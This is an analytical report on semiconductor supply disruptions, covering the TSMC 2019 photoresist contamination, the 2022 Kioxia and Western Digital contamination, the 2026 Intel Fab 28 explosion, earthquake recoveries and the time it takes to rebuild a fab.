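Staff notice a fire or a power cut at once, but a bad batch of chemicals can go unnoticed for weeks. The machines run normally and the wafers keep moving, so losses grow every day until tests find fewer working chips than usual. When bad chemicals contaminated wafers at TSMC in January 2019, the company reported no damaged machines and no halt to the line.

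### Time to detection

For contamination, the loss depends mostly on how long the plant runs before anyone notices:

wafers lost ≈ output rate × (time to detection + time to find the source and restart)

Time to detection is the time between the first use of a bad material and the moment someone notices a problem. Suppose the example plant, which finishes 1,000 wafers a day, uses a bad material at a step 20 days before the end of the route and discovers the damage only when it tests finished wafers. When the first spoiled wafer reaches the test on day 20, about 20,000 more are behind it. If engineers then need five days to find the source and restart the line, the plant loses 1,000 × (20 + 5) = 25,000 wafers. Customers receive nothing for 25 days, although the line stops for only five.

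The rule of thumb from the first section gives the same result, since 20 of the 90 batches on the line are bad and the stoppage adds five days.

If the plant inspects wafers partway along the route and catches the problem after two days, it loses 7,000 wafers. Finding the source in three days instead of five would have saved only 2,000. Fabs therefore measure some wafers between steps, even though each measurement adds to the cycle time. These measurements matter more for advanced chips, because a plant that relied on final tests would find the problem later on a 120-day route than on a six-week one.

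The formula is rough because it assumes that each wafer is exposed to the bad material only once and that every affected wafer is lost. A material used on several layers may reach more of the line, and most chips on an affected wafer may still work. If yield in the example fell from 70% to 50%, the 20,000 affected wafers would still contain five-sevenths of the usual number of good chips, so the loss would equal about 5,700 wafers. Whether the owner sells the remaining good chips depends on how much it trusts them, since a chip that passes its tests may still fail early.

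### TSMC's Fab 14B, January 2019

On 19 January 2019, TSMC found abnormally low yields on 12nm and 16nm wafers at Fab 14B in Tainan, southern Taiwan. It traced the problem to one batch of photoresist, a light-sensitive coating. TSMC said the batch came from "a well-performing" supplier (Taipei Times, 2019).

TSMC disclosed this ten days later and thought the damage was modest. It expected to replace most of the affected wafers before the end of March and the rest in the second quarter, and it left its revenue forecast unchanged, as 凌 reported in *TSMC* (2019). On the same day, bit-tech (2019) cited a Taiwanese report that more than 10,000 wafers were affected and a TSMC director who said that not all of them needed to be scrapped.

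TSMC (2019) revised the estimate on 15 February. It explained that abnormal treatment of one component had left a foreign polymer in the photoresist, and that it had noticed the effect only later, when yield deviated from normal. After assessing all the affected wafers, it decided to scrap more than it had first planned, to ensure the quality of what it delivered. It expected to lose about $550 million of revenue in the first quarter and regain it in the second.

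TSMC took 27 days to measure the problem after discovering it, which probably explains why the revenue moved into the next quarter. When it discovered the problem on 19 January, TSMC still had 71 days to make replacements before the end of March. That is a little less than the industry's average cycle of 12 weeks, but perhaps enough for urgent lots. By 15 February it had 44 days, and few wafers started that late could have been ready in time.

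TSMC offset part of the loss by bringing forward production planned for the second quarter. Together with some extra demand, this added about $230 million to first-quarter revenue. The company lowered its forecast from $7.3–7.4 billion to $7.0–7.1 billion, and actual revenue was $7.1 billion. In the *Q1 2019 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2019), Wei put the net effect of the incident at about 3.5% of the quarter's revenue, or roughly $250 million. This is less than the $320 million the February figures imply, perhaps because TSMC replaced some wafers sooner than it had expected.

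TSMC also expected to recover most of the lost profit. It forecast that the incident would take NT$0.42 off first-quarter earnings per share and add NT$0.34 to the second quarter's, so about a fifth of the lost profit would be gone for good. TSMC booked a loss of NT$3.4 billion, or about $110 million. That looks small, because at its usual margins, wafers that sell for $550 million should cost around $310 million to make. The difference would make sense if many of the scrapped wafers were only partly finished, but the accounts don't break the figure down.

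### How many wafers, and for how long?

TSMC never published the number of wafers it scrapped. *TSMC's Fab 14B Photoresist Material Incident* (Shilov, 2019) mentions press reports of 10,000 to 30,000 and notes that TSMC confirmed neither figure. The press also named Nvidia, MediaTek and Huawei's chip subsidiary HiSilicon as affected customers, again without confirmation.

The press reports probably undercounted the wafers, perhaps because they began before TSMC decided to scrap more. Even 30,000 wafers, the top of the reported range, would have to sell for more than $18,000 each to account for $550 million in revenue, which seems far too much for a process two generations behind TSMC's newest. At the $4,000 to $5,000 that Samsung lost per affected wafer in Austin, $550 million would be well over 100,000 wafers, though that comparison is loose.

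TSMC scrapped wafers worth about a month's sales of its 16nm generation. These processes brought in 16% of its wafer revenue that quarter, which is at most $1.1 billion. Had the missing $550 million arrived on time, the processes would have brought in around $1.7 billion, so the loss was about a third of a quarter's sales. Demand was weak that winter, so this would be less than a month of full production.

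The bad photoresist was probably in use for weeks before anyone noticed, since TSMC would hardly have had to scrap so much if it had caught the problem within a day or two. The evidence doesn't show that the delay was as long as a month. TSMC has not said when it first used the batch, and a shorter period of use could have done as much damage if several layers of a wafer needed the same photoresist.

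### Kioxia and Western Digital, 2022

Three years later contamination hit two sites at once. Kioxia, a Japanese maker of flash memory (the chips that store data in phones and computers), runs plants at Yokkaichi in central Japan and Kitakami in the north-east, about 600 kilometres apart. It shared their output with Western Digital, an American storage company. On 9 February 2022 Western Digital (2022) announced that a contaminated material was affecting production at both sites and would reduce its supply of flash memory by at least 6.5 exabytes (6.5 billion gigabytes).

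In its *Notice Regarding Production Status of Yokkaichi Plant and Kitakami Plant* (2022), published a day later, Kioxia dated the suspected contamination to late January and said it had partly affected the plants' 3D flash memory, in which the storage cells sit in stacked layers. It did not expect any effect on shipments of older, flat flash memory. The Japan Times (2022) reported that the companies did not identify the cause, so outsiders could not have told an accident from sabotage. Both sites had trouble at the same time, which suggests they shared a bad supply, but neither company confirmed that one supplier or batch was responsible.

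On 2 March Western Digital (2022) reported that both plants had returned to normal operations in late February, about a month after the contamination. It raised its estimate of the loss to about 7 exabytes, most of which would fall between January and June. Resuming normal operations did not immediately restore full output. Kioxia warned in its *Notice Regarding Production Status Update of Yokkaichi Plant and Kitakami Plant* (2022) that shipments of 3D flash would suffer while the plants returned to full production.

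Western Digital's shipments were slow to recover. Its *Fiscal Third Quarter 2022 Financial Results* (2022) reported that flash memory shipments fell by 14% in the January to March quarter. On the *WDC Q3 2022 Earnings Call* (2022) in late April, its chief executive, David Goeckeler, said that most of the 7-exabyte loss had fallen in that quarter. He expected shipments to grow in the next quarter but added that "we won't be all the way back". TrendForce's *Rising Contract Pricing Offsets Falling Demand* (2022) later reported growth of 6%, which left shipments about 9% below their level before the contamination. Part of that gap may reflect fewer orders, because demand for consumer products was weakening by then. On the supply side alone, Goeckeler's forecast still puts the return to normal shipments at least four months after the plants were running normally.

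Kioxia published no figure for its loss. Stice (2022), chief semiconductor analyst at the research firm Omdia, assumed that Kioxia had lost about as much as Western Digital or slightly more, and estimated that the two had lost 13.5 to 14.0 exabytes together. That was 23–24% of their joint output for the quarter and 8–9% of the industry's. When an analyst asked Goeckeler whether Kioxia had lost proportionally as much, he declined to speak for Kioxia but pointed out that the two companies manufactured jointly. Omdia's assumption therefore seems reasonable, though nobody has confirmed it.

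Wu, Yeh and Ao (2022), in *NAND Flash Pricing Set to Spike 5-10% in Q2*, a TrendForce analysis, put the loss at 13% of the partners' output for the quarter, much lower than Omdia's estimate. The estimates differ mainly because TrendForce counted only Western Digital's loss of 6.5 exabytes and warned that the total could rise. Omdia's percentage equals about 21 days of the partners' total production.

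### What memory prices did

TrendForce had expected a slight surplus of flash memory all year, with prices under downward pressure. After the announcement, Wu and colleagues forecast that prices would rise by 5–10% in the second quarter, and TrendForce's *NAND Flash Pricing to Gain 5~10% in 2Q22* (2022) repeated the forecast at the end of March. Contract prices rose by about 3–8%, slightly less than forecast, and TrendForce attributed the rise to the contamination. Strong orders from data centers also supported prices that spring, so the contamination may not explain the whole increase.

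The price rise lasted one quarter. Buyers had stocked up because of the contamination, and those stocks became a heavy burden when laptop sales slowed, according to Lin's *Q3 NAND Flash Product Price Drop Deteriorates to 13~18%* (2022). TrendForce had originally forecast a third-quarter fall of 8–13%, rather than 13–18%. For unpackaged flash wafers, whose prices react fastest, TrendForce's *Sellers Under Heavy Inventory Pressure* (2022) forecast a fall of 30–35% by the start of September. Inflation and the war in Ukraine were also cutting demand, so prices would probably have fallen anyway, but the buyers' reaction to the shortage seems to have made the later surplus worse.

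### One fab against two sites

| | TSMC, 2019 | Kioxia and Western Digital, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Plants affected | one fab | two sites, some 600 km apart |
| Source | one supplier's batch of photoresist | not identified |
| First estimate of the loss | no change to forecast revenue | at least 6.5 exabytes (Western Digital) |
| Later estimate | $550 million of revenue delayed | about 7 exabytes (Western Digital); 13.5–14.0 for both (Omdia) |
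| Size of the loss | about a month of sales on the affected processes | about 3 weeks of the partners' flash output |
| Loss booked | about $110 million | $203 million in one quarter, at Western Digital alone |
| Shipments | made up in the next quarter, by TSMC's forecast | still below normal in the next quarter |

The two losses were similar in days of output but affected very different shares of the market. TSMC lost wafers on one generation of technology in one fab, while Kioxia and Western Digital lost close to a tenth of the world's quarterly output of flash memory. A second site protects a company from fires, earthquakes and local power cuts, but it helps much less against a bad material if both sites buy from the same source.

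TSMC kept its customers' orders, but the flash makers lost some of theirs. Customers with 16nm designs had little choice but to wait, and TSMC had room to remake the wafers because business was poor. Its revenue that quarter was 24.5% lower than in the previous quarter. Flash buyers can switch suppliers more easily, at least if they have already qualified more than one. Kioxia's shipments, measured in bits, fell by more than 20% in the second quarter of 2022, although pandemic closures of packaging and testing plants contributed. Micron, an American rival, raised its shipments by 17–19% and had record flash revenue, partly because computer makers bought more from it after the contamination. If a processor fab were contaminated, an AI developer would be in a position more like that of TSMC's customers.

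### Faster inspection and supplier checks since

In February 2019 TSMC said it had strengthened the inspection of wafers on the line and tightened control of incoming materials. In April Wei listed three measures:

- better tests of materials when they arrive at TSMC;
- stricter methods, agreed with all suppliers, for certifying the quality of what they deliver;
- monitoring of wafers both on and off the production line, to keep defects from slipping through.

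The tests and certification should make it less likely that a bad batch reaches a wafer, and monitoring helps the plant detect one sooner if it does. In the example plant, cutting the detection time from 20 days to five would reduce the loss from 25,000 wafers to 10,000, an average of 1,000 wafers for each day saved.

It is unclear how much TSMC improved, because the company described the measures itself and gave no detection times from before or after the incident. A supplier's good record is not much reassurance either, since the supplier of the 2019 batch had one. Tests on arrival can find only the faults that somebody thought to test for, and TSMC said it needed tighter controls because its technology was becoming more complex.

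The contamination at Kioxia and Western Digital happened three years after TSMC announced its measures, so the industry still had the problem. It is weak evidence about whether TSMC's measures work, because the plants belonged to other companies and made a different kind of chip. Kioxia said only that it had taken "the necessary measures" to resolve its problem, so it is unclear whether it could now detect a bad material sooner.

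## Spare capacity and why the same stoppage costs more in a sold-out market

TSMC needed only about three months to make up most of the production it lost in 2018 and 2019, because its machines had room for extra wafers. A fab already running at full capacity cannot catch up this way, so a stoppage of the same length hurts its customers more. Spare capacity is the percentage by which a plant, or another plant qualified to make the same chips, can raise production above its normal rate.

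### The catch-up rule

A plant with 20% spare capacity can make 1.2 days' normal output in a day, so it recovers a fifth of a lost day every day. In general:

time to make up a loss = lost production days ÷ spare capacity

The Naka plant's missing capacity added up to about 50 days of normal production. A plant with spare capacity equal to 20% of its normal output needs 50 ÷ 0.20 = 250 days to make up that loss. At 5% it needs 1,000 days, or nearly three years, and with no spare capacity it never makes up the loss.

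Owners usually report a fab's utilisation, which is its output as a share of its maximum. Spare capacity is the rest. A fab at 80% of its maximum can raise output by a quarter, since 100 ÷ 80 = 1.25.

| Utilisation | Spare capacity | Time to make up 10 lost days | Time to make up 50 lost days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 25% | 40 days | 200 days |
| 90% | 11% | 90 days | 450 days |
| 95% | 5% | 190 days | 950 days |
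| 100% | 0 | never | never |

These times are probably too short for a real fab, because queues lengthen as machines fill up. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, the average wait is four times the processing time at 80% utilisation and 19 times at 95%. A plant that tries to catch up by filling every machine therefore lengthens its cycle time, so its managers will want to keep utilisation somewhat below 100%.

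When lost output is never made up, customers get their chips late, but they do not wait forever. Suppose the example plant loses 50 days of production and has no spare capacity. From then on, its customers receive each chip 50 days later than they would have. With 20% spare capacity, the delay shrinks by one day for every five days the plant runs, until it disappears.

The tightest stage of production limits spare capacity, and for Naka in July 2021 that stage was packaging. An owner can also increase output without running more wafers by raising yield. An increase from 60% to 63% gives 5% more working chips, as much as 5% more machine time would.

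### Why idle machines elsewhere may not help

Another plant's free machines can replace lost output only if that plant is qualified to make the chip. Engineers have to set up the chip's process steps on the new machines and run test wafers through them. With a 12-week production cycle and six weeks of packaging and testing, a transfer that begins on the day of an accident would produce its first saleable chips after roughly 18 weeks, even if the plant has the same owner and runs the same process. Rushing urgent lots could shorten this, while reliability tests would lengthen it.

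Most of the stoppages described so far ended sooner than that, so a transfer would have come too late to help much. A plant that qualified for the chip before the accident can help. Keeping a plant qualified costs money, because the owner has to run some wafers of the chip there in good times too. In a sold-out market the qualified plant is also full, so every wafer it takes over displaces one that another customer was waiting for.

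### Intel's Fab 28

Fab 28, at Kiryat Gat in southern Israel, is one of the main plants where Intel makes chips on its 10nm-class processes. Asianet Newsable's *INTC Stock Tumbles After-Hours After Q3 PC Slump* (2026) dates the explosion there to 14 October 2026. It happened during a gas delivery and killed two workers. The police commander at the scene said he saw no sign of a crime.

For two weeks outsiders didn't know how much production had suffered. On Intel's quarterly call on 29 October, chief financial officer David Zinsner said the site had been shut for about two weeks and that he expected it to restart by the end of that week. The Straits Times' *Intel shares drop 21% on Israel factory blast, PC weakness*, which carries a Reuters interview with him, reports that Intel planned to start ramping up production by 1 November.

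The restart seems to have come on time. On Sunday 1 November, the Israeli news site ynet's *באינטל ישראל שוב חוששים מפיטורים אחרי קריסת המניה* reported that work at the fab was resuming that day "in full scope" (translated from Hebrew). The phrase probably refers to staff returning rather than wafer output, since Zinsner had spoken only of beginning a ramp-up, and Naka restarted at under 10% of its capacity. If the fab did restart that day, the stoppage lasted 18 days. Tom's Hardware's *Deadly Intel Fab 28 explosion causes two-week shutdown* (2026) noted that Intel had not said when the plant would return to full capacity.

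Intel expected to lose about $300 million of revenue in the fourth quarter and a similar amount in the first quarter of 2027. Zinsner said almost all of the fourth-quarter loss was in server processors made on the 10nm-class processes. Each quarter's loss equals about 4% of the $7.3 billion in data center revenue that Intel (2026) reported for the third quarter.

He called the estimate preliminary because Intel was still trying to assess "what is usable and what is not usable" among the wafers that had been on the line (Globes, *Kiryat Gat explosion proves costly for Intel*, 2026). The timing of the losses suggests that he expected many to be unusable. Packaging and testing took about six weeks, so chips that had left the fab before the explosion would have kept deliveries going until late November. If every wafer on the line had survived, deliveries would then have stopped for 18 days and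 returned to normal before Christmas. Intel instead forecast a loss of the same size for the first quarter, which points to ruined wafers, a slow ramp-up or both.

By the rule of thumb from the first section, and assuming a 12-week cycle, the total depends heavily on the wafers:

| Share of unfinished wafers lost | Lost production days |
|---|---|
| none | 18 |
| a quarter, as at Naka | 39 |
| half | 60 |

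A slow ramp-up would add to each figure. Globes called the accident the worst documented damage to any Intel factory, which may be right. Tom's Hardware called it the most devastating fab disruption in recent history, but unless the ramp-up was very slow, Fab 28 would have to lose about 60% of its unfinished wafers to match the roughly 70 days of output that Naka's customers lost in 2021. The "six months" of disruption in the Tom's Hardware headline is the two quarters over which Intel spread the lost revenue, not the repair time.

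The same figures give a rough estimate of the plant's share of Intel's supply. If $600 million of revenue corresponds to 60 lost days, Fab 28 brings in about $10 million a day, or an eighth of Intel's data center revenue. If it corresponds to 18 days, the share is about two-fifths. The lower share looks more likely, because the first-quarter loss suggests that wafers were damaged.

### What Intel has said since

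A month after the restart, Zinsner told a UBS investor conference that he still expected the accident to have some effect in the first quarter, according to MarketBeat's *Intel Sees Data Center Chip Shortage Lasting Into 2027 Despite Capacity Push* (2026). He also said a wafer write-off would take a couple of percentage points off the fourth quarter's gross margin. Two percent of $15.5 billion, the midpoint of Intel's revenue forecast, is about $310 million, nearly three times what TSMC booked for its contaminated wafers in 2019. Some of the $310 million may be the cost of the idle plant rather than the wafers.

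The estimate of lost revenue had changed little by 3 December, when NEWSru.co.il's *Intel возобновил работы по строительству нового завода в Кирьят-Гате* (2026) put it at about $600 million over the two quarters.

The nearly 30% fall in Intel's shares after the October results is a poor measure of the accident's effect. Analysts had expected fourth-quarter revenue of about $17 billion, and Intel forecast $15 to $16 billion. The accident accounts for $300 million of the gap, or about a fifth. People at Intel's Israeli operation told ynet that the shares fell mainly because of weak sales of PC processors.

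### Why the rest of Intel could not fill the gap

Tom's Hardware lists four Intel fabs in Arizona that can run 10nm-class processes, but argues that Intel could not use them to replace Fab 28's output because they were already working to meet demand for server processors. It adds that the fabs may not be qualified for the same products, or that a transfer may have taken too much time and money when Fab 28 was about to restart. This is the outlet's analysis, not a statement by Intel, but the 18-week estimate above supports the point about time.

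The shortage also began before the explosion. According to Tom's Hardware's *Two killed, one seriously hurt in explosion at Intel’s chip plant*, Intel's finance chief had said in 2025 that limited capacity on these processes was holding back sales, and that server wafers would get priority. During 2026 the company increased output by improving yields and line speed, and it sold off its stock of finished chips. By the time of the explosion, Intel had therefore already used the measures an owner would normally take after an accident.

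The weak market for personal computers did offer some relief. Laptop and server processors can be made on the same 10nm-class lines, so falling demand for one should free machines for the other. According to the headline of קצבורג (2026), *אינטל מעבירה משאבי ייצור ממעבדי PC למעבדי שרתים*, Intel was moving production resources from PC to server processors. It is uncertain how much of the lost output this could replace, since Intel had already been favouring server wafers for about a year, and Tom's Hardware could not establish whether Fab 28 made any PC processors at all. The shift can't have covered the whole loss, because Intel still forecast one.

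Intel's spare capacity for these chips was probably small but not zero. If it lost 39 days of Fab 28's output and could find an extra 5% of the fab's normal output somewhere, making up the loss would take 780 days, until about the end of 2028. Zinsner's outlook was similar, although he was talking about the whole shortage and not just the accident. He said Intel would be unable to meet all the demand in 2027 and expected the situation to improve in 2028.

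Most of the improvement will come from new capacity for newer chips. Intel plans to more than double its capacity for Granite Rapids, its current server processor, by nearly doubling wafer output in Ireland and restarting a line in Oregon in the second half of 2027. Those lines use a newer process, Intel 3, so they will give customers an alternative to Fab 28's chips rather than more of them, provided the other parts are available. Granite Rapids also needs a chip made on the older process to handle the processor's connections to the rest of the server. IT之家's *英特尔 CFO：AI 智能体推动 CPU 需求增长* (2026), another account of the UBS talk, reports that the substrates on which Intel mounts its chips were also limiting supply.

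Building spare capacity takes far longer than using it. Intel announced Fab 38, a new plant next to Fab 28, in December 2023 and paused work on it in mid-2024. According to NEWSru.co.il, SemiAnalysis estimates that the first half of the plant could start production at the end of 2028 and reach 25,000 wafers a month by early 2030. Intel has not confirmed this. Even without the pause, the plant could hardly have been ready to help in October 2026.

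The loss matters to AI developers because every AI server needs ordinary processors as well as AI chips. Zinsner told the UBS audience that AI agents, which carry out long tasks in many steps, need more ordinary processors per AI chip than earlier uses did. A loss of 4% of one company's data center revenue would not by itself stop any project, but in a sold-out market someone has to go without those processors.

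### Evacuations, fires and stopped output

The number of people evacuated or hurt in a factory fire, which news reports usually give first, is a poor guide to lost production. At Kiryat Gat, the police commander said there was no need to evacuate the workers, and an employee told ynet that the company kept them inside until the evening for fear of the gas outside. The fab then stood idle for more than two weeks. Conversely, staff may leave a fab for an hour and the plant may lose almost nothing if its machines keep working or the wafers wait safely in sealed carriers.

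Several other sites that supply the chip industry had fires in 2026. In June there were fires at the Cheongju campus of SK Hynix, a South Korean memory maker, and in July there was one in Novara, Italy, at a GlobalWafers plant that makes blank silicon wafers. In October and November, fires in Taiwan hit Episil-Precision, which grows extra layers of silicon on wafers, and a Panasonic plant that makes circuit-board laminate.

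A fire alone doesn't establish that output stopped. Testing the catch-up rule on these four would take three figures for each of them: the days of output lost, the plant's share of the supply that its customers can use, and the spare capacity of the other qualified suppliers. For a whole market the rule becomes:

time to make up a loss ≈ plant's share of supply × its lost production days ÷ spare capacity of the market

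The table applies this to a 30-day stoppage. The shares are invented, and none of them is an estimate for the four companies.

| Plant's share of supply | Days of market output lost | Time to make up, 5% spare capacity | Time to make up, 1% spare capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.6 | no shortfall | about 60 days |
| 10% | 3 | about 60 days | about 300 days |
| 30% | 9 | about 180 days | about 900 days |

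In the top row, at 5% spare capacity, the other suppliers can raise output by more than the burned plant's share, so the market never runs short. This may be why many factory fires have no visible effect on the chip supply. At 1% spare capacity, the output lost in the same fire takes two months to make up. For the largest plant, making up the loss takes half a year at 5% and two and a half years at 1%.

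Material suppliers, such as makers of laminate or blank wafers, have a shorter production route than fabs, so they should lose less work in progress when they stop. But a plant with a small share of the world's output may be the only qualified source for a particular product.

### What inventories hide

Stocks of finished chips are the other protection against an outage. If the example plant loses 50 days of output and its customers hold 30 days of stock, the customers go without chips for 20 days. If they hold 60 days of stock, they don't run out, and an outsider watching prices and shipments could miss the outage.

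The stock still has to be refilled, though, and the extra chips come from the same spare capacity. With 20% spare capacity, the refill still takes 250 days, and another accident before then would hit customers who have less to fall back on. Buyers may also react to an outage by ordering more than they need, as flash memory buyers did in 2022. This empties the maker's stock faster and makes the shortage look larger than the lost output.

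Stocks were low in parts of the market in 2026. Intel had run down its stock of finished server processors before the explosion, and Zinsner cited low inventory as one reason the first quarter of 2027 would start slowly.

The evidence for memory chips is less direct. Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, spoke in October of an "unprecedented memory crunch", and Asianet Newsable reports that he expected soaring memory prices to remain a severe problem for the industry into 2027. Buyers with ample stock would be unlikely to pay such prices, so most probably held little. Some large buyers may have held a good deal, since those who can afford to stockpile do so during a shortage. For everyone else, a stoppage at a memory plant that might have gone unnoticed in a slack year could now mean missed deliveries.

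Intel's customers, by contrast, had too many processors for personal computers, and Zinsner thought they might still be working through them in the second quarter of 2027. If the explosion had stopped a line that made only those chips, the stocks would probably have covered 18 days of lost output, and Intel might have lost little revenue.

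## Losing a whole plant or a whole region

Most of the stoppages described so far hit one company, and often only part of one plant. That made recovery easier. After the 2021 fire, for example, equipment makers could serve Renesas ahead of customers whose needs were less urgent. A disaster that damaged many fabs at once might leave few people or machines to spare. Earthquakes are the best available test of this, because they can hit a chipmaker's plants, its suppliers and its power supply on the same day.

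### Naka after March 2011

The magnitude 9.0 earthquake of 11 March 2011 stopped the Naka plant ten years before the fire. It also disrupted other Renesas factories, and the company reported soon afterwards that seven of them were restarting but had not yet returned to their earlier output. Naka itself had very little power, because the earthquake had severely damaged a nearby substation.

Engineers found that the clean room and production facilities were usable, and on 28 March the company set a July target for restarting. According to Renesas (2011), test production began in late April, and mass production resumed on 1 June on the 200mm line and 6 June on the 300mm line, 82 and 87 days after the earthquake. The 300mm line restarted 29 days after the fire.

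In a schedule published in May and reported by the electronics news site Evertiq (2011), Renesas expected both lines to take in as many wafers as before the earthquake by the end of July, about day 142, and to ship their first products from the end of August. The first shipments would come about 12 weeks after the first new wafers, which is roughly one cycle time, so Renesas seems to have counted on few, if any, of the wafers that were on the line in March.

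If the 300mm line climbed steadily from zero on 6 June to full capacity at the end of July, it lost the equivalent of 114 days of full production, 87 while it was shut and 27 during the ramp-up. If the earthquake also ruined all the work in progress, the line lost another 12 weeks' output, for a total of about 200 days. Customers lost roughly 70 days of output in the fire.

Renesas expected supply to return to its earlier level by the end of October, but in June it revised that to the end of September, about day 203. Both forecasts included chips from the company's other factories and from outside manufacturers. CIOL, a technology news site, reported that outsourcing would provide much of the restored supply, although faster repairs at Naka were the main reason for the earlier date. Meanwhile, the shortage of Renesas's chips had forced Japanese carmakers to halve their production rates.

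Renesas got outside help even in a national emergency. Evertiq (2011) reported in April that more than 2,000 workers from outside the company were assisting at Naka, more than the 1,600 a day who came after the fire. Most of Japan's industry was outside the worst-hit area and could send people. Damage also varied widely within the area. By April Renesas had about 85% of its wafer capacity back, and Naka accounted for about 15%, so nearly all of the remaining loss was there.

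Another earthquake hit the Naka plant on 22 November 2016. Renesas restored full capacity by 6 a.m. on 25 November, although a second earthquake interrupted the work. Better preparation may explain some of the improvement since 2011, but the shaking was also much weaker, so comparing the two recoveries doesn't show how much preparation helped.

### Taiwan in April 2024 and January 2025

Taiwan is a more relevant test because it makes most of the world's AI processors. A magnitude 7.2 earthquake, the island's largest in 25 years, struck on 3 April 2024. TSMC's finance chief, Wendell Huang, said on the *Q1 2024 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2024) that more than 70% of the machines in the company's fabs were working again within ten hours, and all of them by the end of the third day. The fabs kept their power and had no structural damage. None of the most critical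 machines broke, including the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that print the finest patterns.

TSMC had to scrap some wafers after the earthquake but expected to make up most of the lost output within the quarter. It estimated its loss at about NT$3 billion ($92 million) after insurance and expected the earthquake to lower its gross margin for the quarter by half a percentage point. The 2018 computer virus had lowered its quarterly gross margin by about one point.

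Comparable figures for TSMC's neighbours are harder to find. Micron, which makes much of its memory in Taiwan, estimated that the earthquake would reduce its supply for one quarter by up to a mid-single-digit percentage. That would be up to roughly four or five days of output, so Micron probably lost a larger share of its output than TSMC did.

The earthquake of 21 January 2025 was weaker, at magnitude 6.4, but it cost TSMC more. TSMC (2025) estimated the loss at NT$5.3 billion, or about $161 million, after insurance. The Taipei Times (2025) attributes the difference to location, since this earthquake affected the science park in southern Taiwan where TSMC makes many of its 3nm and 5nm chips. According to TrendForce's *TSMC Expects Q1 Revenue at Lower End of Guidance due to Earthquake* (2025), normal production resumed within a few days.

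TSMC again published no wafer count, and the press estimates are far apart:

- Tom's Hardware's *Earthquake may have affected 20,000 TSMC wafers* gives 10,000 to 20,000 wafers, some of which TSMC might still finish. TSMC's average output was about 37,000 wafers a day, so this is about half a day's production at most.
- Taiwanese press reports collected by TrendForce add up to more than 55,000 wafers, about a day and a half of production.

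TSMC's net loss works out to about $8,000 per wafer if it lost 20,000 wafers, and less than $3,000 per wafer if it lost 55,000. The second figure seems too low for a site that makes such advanced chips, so the estimate of 20,000 wafers looks more plausible, unless insurers covered much of the damage or most of the ruined wafers were early in production.

In February 2025 TSMC warned that first-quarter revenue would be near the bottom of its forecast range of $25.0 to $25.8 billion. According to TSMC (2025), actual revenue was $25.53 billion, slightly above the middle of that range. On the *TSM Q1 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), Huang said the company had recovered much of the lost production. Stronger demand than expected may also have raised revenue, so the figure doesn't prove that TSMC replaced every lost wafer.

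Hutcheson, in *The Chip Insider*, credits the short stoppage to decades of learning from earlier earthquakes. According to its annual report for 2024, TSMC anchors machines to the floor, installs seismic isolation and keeps itself ready to salvage damaged tools, and it now builds these protections into new fabs. Digitimes reported that newly built fabs had more than 80% of their machines back within ten hours of the 2024 earthquake, compared with 70% overall. This is some evidence that the newer designs work, although those fabs may also have shaken less.

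| Earthquake | Restart | Full capacity | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renesas Naka, March 2011 | day 82 to 87 | about day 142 (plan) | about 114 to 200 days of the 300mm line's output (estimate) |
| Renesas Naka, November 2016 | in stages over three days | day 3 | no figure published |
| TSMC, April 2024 | over 70% of machines in 10 hours | day 3 | about $92 million |
| TSMC, January 2025 | no date published | within a few days | about $161 million |

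These results are encouraging, but the TSMC cases were mild. The power stayed on, the buildings were sound and suppliers could still reach the company. The cases show that an earthquake can shake a whole region without causing a long outage, though they are weak evidence about one strong enough to break buildings and cut off power for weeks. That would look more like Naka in 2011 or worse.

### Building a new plant instead of repairing the old one

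None of the owners in these cases had to replace a whole fab. Estimates of how long that would take have to come from new plants, which owners build under less pressure than they would after a disaster.

A widely used figure comes from TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), where Wei said that it takes more than five years to develop a technology, prepare the capacity and reach high-volume production, and five to seven for A14, the generation after 2nm. Those figures include inventing the process, so they don't directly measure how long a rebuild would take. A company rebuilding a destroyed 3nm fab would already know how to make 3nm chips and would spend most of the time on construction, machines and ramp-up.

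TSMC's first fab in Arizona is the best-documented case of how long a new fab takes to build and bring into production. The company announced it in 2020 and planned to start production in 2024. Construction began in 2021. In 2023 TSMC postponed production to 2025, blaming a shortage of skilled workers. By April 2024 the fab was making engineering wafers, which are for testing and not for sale, and it entered volume production in the fourth quarter, earlier than the revised plan. Building and equipping the plant therefore took about three years, and qualification and the first ramp-up took another six to eight months.

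| TSMC project | Process | Earlier plan | Actual or latest date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona, first fab | 4nm | 2024, then 2025 | fourth quarter of 2024 |
| Arizona, second fab | 3nm | 2028 | third quarter of 2027 (expected) |
| Arizona, third fab | 2nm or newer | by 2030 | 2028 at the earliest |
| Kumamoto, Japan, second fab | 3nm, originally older processes | end of 2027 | 2028 (expected) |
| Southern Taiwan, new lines | 3nm | – | first half of 2027 (expected) |

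The planned dates for the second and third Arizona fabs are the ones TSMC gave in April 2024. SemiWiki, a chip industry site, reposted a TSMC statement that gives the second half of 2027 for the second fab, and NOWnews, a Taiwanese news site, reported in October 2026 that TSMC had narrowed this to the third quarter. The date for the third fab comes from United Daily News. In April 2026, Focus Taiwan, an English-language news service, reported the dates for southern Taiwan and Kumamoto.

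Strong demand has moved up the schedule for TSMC's second Arizona fab by at least several months. Even so, volume production will start more than three years after the building topped out in spring 2024. TSMC may have waited deliberately for part of that time, since it did not install the machines until 2026. The company has been faster in Japan with older technology. Its first Kumamoto fab started production at the end of 2024, a little under three years after construction began in 2022.

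Taiwan is probably the quickest place to build. TSMC broke ground on Fab 18, its main 5nm plant, in January 2018 and began volume production in the second quarter of 2020, a little over two years later. An owner replacing a lost plant there would have experienced builders nearby, unless the disaster had affected them too. Equipment could be the bigger obstacle. In July 2026 Huang said that TSMC foresaw no bottlenecks in its expansion because it works with its tool suppliers well in advance. A chipmaker replacing a plant after a disaster could not give its suppliers that notice.

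A new plant also takes time to build up output. TSMC's 2nm process entered volume production in the fourth quarter of 2025, but it brought in only 3% of wafer revenue in the second quarter of 2026 and 8% in the third. Some of that delay came from the process being new, which would not slow a replacement plant. But any plant has to qualify its machines and fill its production line with wafers, and an AI processor takes five to seven months to go from blank wafer to finished module. Including construction, a replacement in Taiwan would take roughly three years if all goes well, and about four at the pace of the first Arizona fab.

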